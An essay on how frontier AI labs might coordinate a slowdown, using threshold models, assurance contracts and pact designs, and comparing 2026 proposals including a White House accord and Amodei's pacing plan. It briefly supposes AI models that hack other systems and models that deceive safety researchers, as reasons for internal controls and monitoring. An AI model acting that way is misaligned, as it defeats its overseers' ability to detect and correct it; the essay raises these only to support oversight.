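When Altman, Musk and Hassabis backed Amodei on 12 September, none of the four said how much their companies would slow down, when they would start, or what would happen to a company that did not slow down. An agreement would have to settle these terms and keep each lab from waiting for another to go first. Sociologists and economists have studied that waiting problem for decades, but their examples involve riots and flood defences, so applying their work to AI labs is an inference.

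### Why one lab can stop the others from slowing

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) gives each person a *threshold*, the number or share of others who must act before it is worthwhile for that person to join them. In Granovetter's best-known example, 100 people in a crowd have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 starts a riot, the person with a threshold of 1 joins in, and eventually everyone is rioting. If the second person's threshold were 2 instead of 1, only one person would riot, although the two crowds are almost identical.

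Suppose there are five labs. Lab A will slow down whatever the others do, B will slow once one other lab has, C once two have, D once three have and E once four have. A starts and the rest follow one by one. But if B's threshold rises from one lab to two, B and C both wait for a second lab to slow, and no lab will go second. The average threshold rises only from 2 to 2.2, but the number of labs that slow falls from five to one.

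All five labs would be content to slow down together, because each would know that four others were doing the same. But if A slowed down alone and the other four raced past it, an outsider might conclude that most of the industry opposed slowing down. The table shows how different these two outcomes can be.

| Thresholds of labs A to E | Who slows if each waits to see the others act | Largest group willing to slow together |
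|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | All five | All five |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4 | Only A | All five |
| 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 | Nobody | All five |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, never | Only A | A, B, C and D |
| 0, 2, 2, 4, never | Only A | A, B and C |

Reputation could raise a leader's threshold, meaning the number of rivals that must slow down before the leader will. A leader who would slow down alongside one rival on the merits might wait for three, because the board would forgive a mistake that most of the industry had made. Competition over payoffs has a similar effect when each additional rival that slows reduces what a lab loses by slowing. But a lab that would profit from racing no matter how many others stopped has no threshold, so a commitment conditional on the number of signatories would not lead it to slow down.

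The endorsements of 12 September look a bit like one of Granovetter's chains, since three leaders followed Amodei within nine hours and Zuckerberg did not. Leaders presumably have much lower thresholds for endorsing a slowdown than for carrying one out.

### Promises that take effect together

Labs stuck in the second row of the table could each sign a promise to slow down that takes effect only once enough others have signed, so none would have to slow down first. Economists call this an *assurance contract*. In 1989, Mark Bagnoli and Barton Lipman analysed a version in which people pledge money toward a shared project and get it back if the total falls short.

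*The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) uses the example of a town that needs a dike to hold back a flood. If everyone helps, each person gains 900. Someone who stays at home while the others build it gains 950, and someone who works alone loses 100 for nothing.

If the mayor promises that work will start only when enough people have turned up, nobody risks wasting their effort. But anyone who stays at home still gets 950 if the others build the dike. So the mayor announces that work will start only if the whole town agrees to help. A single refusal then means no dike, so each person does best by agreeing, provided they expect everyone else to.

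That proviso is a serious weakness. If walking to the town hall takes even a little effort, people who expect the plan to fail will stay at home, and it will fail. For a lab leader, joining a conditional commitment could mean admitting to investors that the company may be going too fast. A leader who expected other labs to refuse would have no reason to do that.

Tabarrok's solution is a *dominant assurance contract*, which pays people who sign if too few others do. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) gives an example in which each person pays $80 toward something worth $100 to them. A signer gains $20 if the contract succeeds, and pays nothing and collects a bonus if it fails. When the contract needs every signature, signing is therefore the better choice whatever the others do, so expecting others to refuse is no longer a reason not to sign.

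Timothy Cason and Robertas Zubrickas found in a 2017 laboratory test that groups funded shared projects more often when offered refund bonuses. Tabarrok (2026), in *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer*, says his own later experiments with these bonuses also worked.

A bonus would be hard to use with AI labs. Suppose a foundation offered each of five labs $1 billion if it signed and the pact failed. If four signed and one refused, the pact would fail and the foundation would owe $4 billion. Labs that didn't want to slow down might sign just to collect the bonus, because they were sure that Meta would refuse. *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* argues that these contracts are unlikely to raise much money when organisers can't tell who values the result enough. In one of Tabarrok's own examples, where only the signers know how much they value the project, the contract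 succeeds only half the time.

Andreas Reischmann and Jörg Oechssler devised a more flexible rule, the *binary conditional contribution mechanism*. Each person says, "I will contribute if at least k people do in total," and picks their own k. The organiser finds the largest group whose conditions all hold, and everyone in it contributes. In their laboratory experiments, people contributed more under this rule than when they simply chose whether to give. If labs answered honestly, the rule would find the groups in the last column of the table above, so one lab holding out would not necessarily defeat the plan.

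All three arrangements solve the problem of getting labs to join, but none makes a lab keep its word. In the experiments, the organiser could collect each contribution as soon as the conditions held, but a slowdown goes on for months inside buildings that rivals can't enter. In a prisoner's dilemma, a lab would sign an assurance contract, wait for the others to slow and then cheat. A refund bonus would only give it more reason to sign. Having each lab name its own k would be no better, because a lab planning to cheat could choose whatever number brought in the most rivals.

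### What would an agreement need to contain?

The design below combines these ideas with lessons from banks. Its figures are illustrative. It addresses three obstacles: leaders fear looking foolish if they slow down alone, labs lose money by slowing down, and each lab may be wrong about what its rivals would accept.

| Part | A possible version | Obstacle it deals with |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | A 60-day wait before a new model may help build its successor, a cap on computing for capabilities research, and a ceiling on the size of training runs | Profit, since labs can't gain by shifting effort to something the pact leaves out |
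| Trigger | An outside evaluator finds that AI has doubled the speed of a lab's research | Reputation, since the leader is following a rule made earlier |
| Quorum | Four of the five leading labs sign | Profit, since few rivals remain free to race ahead |
| Sealed pledges | A trustee publishes every pledge once the quorum is met, and otherwise none | Reputation, and mistaken beliefs about rivals |
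| Verification | Evaluators inside each lab can read its computing records | Mistaken beliefs, and profit from cheating |
| Penalties | Each lab forfeits a deposit if it breaks the limits | Profit from cheating |
| End date | The pact lapses after 12 months unless the labs renew it, and they leave together | Profit, and the reputation of whoever would leave last |

A pause or conditional commitment could limit model releases, large training runs, or research that AI does on AI. The public would notice a limit on releases, but labs could keep using unreleased models to build stronger ones. That would widen the gap between what a lab has and what its rivals can see, and Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. Large training runs are probably easier to check because they need so many chips, but delaying one run, as Anthropic did, gains little time while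 research continues. Limits on research that AI does on AI would therefore be the most useful, but this research is also the hardest activity for an outsider to observe.

A cap on computing would also need regular revision. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given result each year, a lab that stayed under the same cap could do twice as much the following year.

The trigger in the table is plausible. In November METR published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). An outsider should decide when a lab has reached the trigger, because a lab close to it has a strong incentive to interpret ambiguous results in its own favor.

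If the pact requires all five labs, any one of them can block it, but if it requires only four, each lab has a reason to stay out, because the fifth would enjoy the extra safety and pick up its rivals' customers. Similarly, in Tabarrok's model, when a contract to build a dike needs only some of the people who would benefit, exactly that number sign and the others get the dike without paying. I would still choose four, since one lab refusing outright seems more likely than labs competing to be the one left out, but the choice depends on how much the fifth lab could gain.

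Sealed pledges would help most if leaders underestimate one another's willingness to slow down. Suppose all five would slow down if the others did, but each thinks any given rival is only 70 per cent likely to agree. If those chances are independent, each leader sees only a 24 per cent chance that all four rivals would agree. Few would risk a public offer at those odds. A sealed offer would do little damage if it failed, because rivals wouldn't learn who had made it. The Federal Reserve's auctions similarly let banks borrow without revealing who they were. But secrecy might be hard to keep. Anthropic now has public shareholders, and its lawyers might conclude that it had to tell them about a promise that could cost billions.

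Verification and penalties can partly replace each other. If a lab could gain $4 billion by secretly breaking the limits and had a 25 per cent chance of being caught, only a deposit of more than $16 billion would deter it. If evaluators raised that chance to 80 per cent, just over $5 billion would be enough. A government could instead penalise a cheating lab by restricting its access to chips, or the other labs could resume at full speed, although that would punish everyone.

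An end date limits what each lab gives up and forces the labs to reconsider whether the pact still makes sense. All the labs should have the same date, so that none looks weak for leaving last. This happened to American banks that took public money in 2008, because they left the programme at different times. Labs could also spend a pause preparing to speed up the day it ended, so they would do better to relax the limits in stages.

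A pact like this resembles the agreements that antitrust law treats most harshly, so the trustee would probably have to be a public body or at least have a government's permission.

### How do the existing proposals compare?

Campaigners have asked lab leaders to promise publicly that they will pause if every other major lab does. This is an assurance contract with a quorum of 100 per cent. Leaders give up little by making the promise, and none of them would have to pause alone. But a promise to "pause" leaves open which work would stop, who would check and when work could start again, so two leaders could make it in good faith and mean different things. And if Zuckerberg refused, the others would not have to pause. The promise could still be a useful start, because a leader who has made it in public will find it harder to refuse a detailed version later.

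Six executives signed something more formal at the White House on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists them as Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies should have four layers of protection:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, and keep it from hacking other systems
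- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The White House AI safety accord sets no limit on the pace of development and creates no legal duties. President Trump called it "morally binding", so a company that ignored it would risk only its reputation. The signers wrote that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which is close to what Zuckerberg had said when he rejected an industry-wide slowdown. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the companies had already adopted several of the accord's practices.

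That probably explains why everyone signed, since a promise that asks for little beyond what companies already do has a threshold close to zero for each of them. A president had also brought them together, as Henry Paulson did with the nine bankers in 2008, so nobody had to go first. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told journalists the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks treated it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. The agreement to meet regularly to set standards may be the most useful part for a later pact, because the labs could use those meetings to discuss limits if the government ever wants them to.

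The first step in Amodei's September plan is for each lab to give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. These *embedded evaluators* would check that the lab kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in this way. Amodei committed Anthropic to this step without waiting for anyone else. The second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and the third is for their governments to seek coordination with authoritarian ones.

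Starting with evaluators was sensible, because they would make later promises easier to believe and admitting them slows a lab very little. With the right records, they could tell whether a lab had used a new model for research during a waiting period. But a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can also ask them to leave, and they can check only the systems they know about. Citigroup had both supervisors and independent risk staff, but they did not prevent its mortgage losses. The September plan also had no quorum, so rivals could not tell from it what Anthropic would do if they agreed to slow down.

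By November, Amodei was relying more on law, setting out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains that the rules would cover only companies at or near the frontier and the fifth principle would block the training or release of models whose safety had not kept up with their capabilities. The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen.

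| Proposal | What it limits | When it applies | Who checks | What happens to a lab that breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigners' promise | "Development", often undefined | When every major lab agrees | Nobody named | Loss of reputation |
| White House Accord | Nothing about pace | Since September 2026 | Internal teams, outside auditors and boards | Loss of reputation |
| Anthropic's own wait | Use of a new model for capabilities research, for 14 days | Whatever rivals do | Embedded evaluators could | Loss of reputation |
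| Amodei's five principles | Training, internal use and release, plus a wait of 60 to 90 days | If Congress passes a law | Evaluators, auditors and a government agency | The government can block the model |

A law needs no quorum, because it binds unwilling labs too, and labs that obey it don't risk an antitrust suit. It also gives a leader the best excuse to offer investors. The two waiting periods suggest how much it matters that a law binds rivals. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait alone, but Amodei would accept one four to six times as long if his rivals had to wait too. The Straits Times took the difference as a sign of the pressure on Anthropic. The difference is also some evidence that he sees the contest among American labs as an assurance game, though he might have chosen 14 days simply because the wait is an experiment.

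The fifth principle leaves the most room for argument, because someone has to judge whether a model's safety has improved enough. Lifland supports giving the government power to block models but doubts that it can avoid disputed decisions while the science of risk assessment is so immature. He prefers caps on the computing power that labs use for AI research. Inspectors can measure computing power far more easily than safety, although a cap would slow harmless research too.

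Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complained in mid-November that nobody knew what pacing meant in practice, which let opponents attack things that supporters didn't want. Amodei's principles partly address this complaint. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, objects to the whole approach. He compares the labs to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who in his view has to stop. He had taken Amodei's first essay as an offer to slow to 50, but thinks the 14-day wait is closer to slowing to 85.

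### Labs outside the pact, and China

A pact among the leading labs would give everyone else a chance to catch up. Suppose the signatories are six months ahead of the best outsider. If they halt completely, the outsider catches up in six months. If they continue at half speed, the outsider needs 12 months, but the signatories make six months' worth of progress in that time. Either way, the signatories end up six months behind where they would have been. So a gentler limit doesn't let them delay their progress by more than their lead before the outsider catches up, unless something also slows the outsider.

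Some things might keep a lab outside the pact from overtaking the signatories. An outsider that learns by copying the leaders' models would have less to copy if the leaders slowed down. A government could apply the same limits to every lab in the country, or restrict the sale of chips to labs that refused them. The pact could also include an escape clause that lifted the limits if an outsider came within, say, two months of the signatories. That would reassure the signatories' investors, but it would end the slowdown just when a less careful lab was about to take the lead.

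China is the most important case, because no American law can bind its labs. Parekh cites Amodei's estimate that American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. In September, Amodei wrote that "an extra year or two" before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the risk, and that coordinated pacing could provide this time without sacrificing the American lead. These claims are hard to reconcile if China continues at full speed, since a delay of one or two years would erase that lead.

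Amodei proposes lengthening the American lead by tightening controls on chip exports while also talking to China. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has other ways to slow China, and that its advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. But export controls may make the talks harder. By 14 September, China was calling the idea of pacing a "Cold War tactic", according to the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. The plan could easily look that way from Beijing, since American companies were proposing to coordinate with one another while their government withheld chips from Chinese rivals. The two countries have since set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. It could help stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it is far from an agreement on how fast to develop AI.

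Lifland and Amodei draw opposite conclusions from the short American lead over China. Lifland's group at the AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible. A pause would give the country more time and show China that it was serious, and the government could then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American labs would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead, while the government looked for ways to slow China down.

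Amodei thinks halting is "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it believed otherwise. Leicht objects on more practical grounds that a country would blunder if it halted and later resumed from a weaker position.

Much of this disagreement depends on how long safety research needs. If a year or two is enough, American labs might get most of that time from a lead lengthened by export controls. Lifland thinks many years are necessary. In that case, an agreement with China is essential, and it makes sense to start negotiating before the lead shrinks. Nobody knows which estimate is right. Some researchers would add that safety research made little progress before large language models existed, but Amodei calls today's models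 a "gold mine of insight".

An early pause would also be risky, because Chinese leaders might see it as a chance to catch up rather than as proof of good faith. The Americans could limit their loss by pausing for a fixed period, such as three months, and extending the pause only if China took a step that they could verify. That would preserve most of the American lead and give China a reason to respond.

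Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, considers international restraint the hardest part of the problem, and is fairly pessimistic even about domestic regulation. But he warns against assuming that political will won't change, since it could shift dramatically once AI starts to transform the world. Governments would then find it much easier to adopt a pact they had already drafted than to devise a new one.

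### Could the labs slow down together by mistake?

A joint slowdown could also be a case of herding. If Amodei has misjudged the danger and other leaders follow him because they assume he knows something they don't, they are in an information cascade towards caution. Granovetter's model would not reveal the mistake, because it includes only how many labs have acted, not how many had their own reasons to act.

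A group of labs is more likely to judge correctly if its members decide independently than if they copy one another. Suppose each of five labs has a 70 per cent chance of judging correctly whether a slowdown is needed. If four of them copy the first, the group is right 70 per cent of the time, but if each judges independently and all follow the majority, it is right 84 per cent of the time. Real labs would gain less than this, because they read the same research and run similar tests.

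The trustee who collects the pledges could also collect each lab's estimate of the risk, with its reasons, before any lab sees the others'. If the estimates differed widely, the labs would know that they agreed less than their pledges suggested. They could repeat this before each renewal, and an outside group that had never endorsed the slowdown could review the evidence.

Renewal would be a hard decision even then, because a year without serious incidents would not show whether the slowdown had been necessary. The labs would have to rely on what safety researchers had learned, for example whether they had got better at detecting a model that was deceiving them. A mistaken slowdown would delay treatments for patients and reduce companies' revenue, but the labs could speed up again, whereas they might not be able to reverse the effects of a mistaken decision to race.
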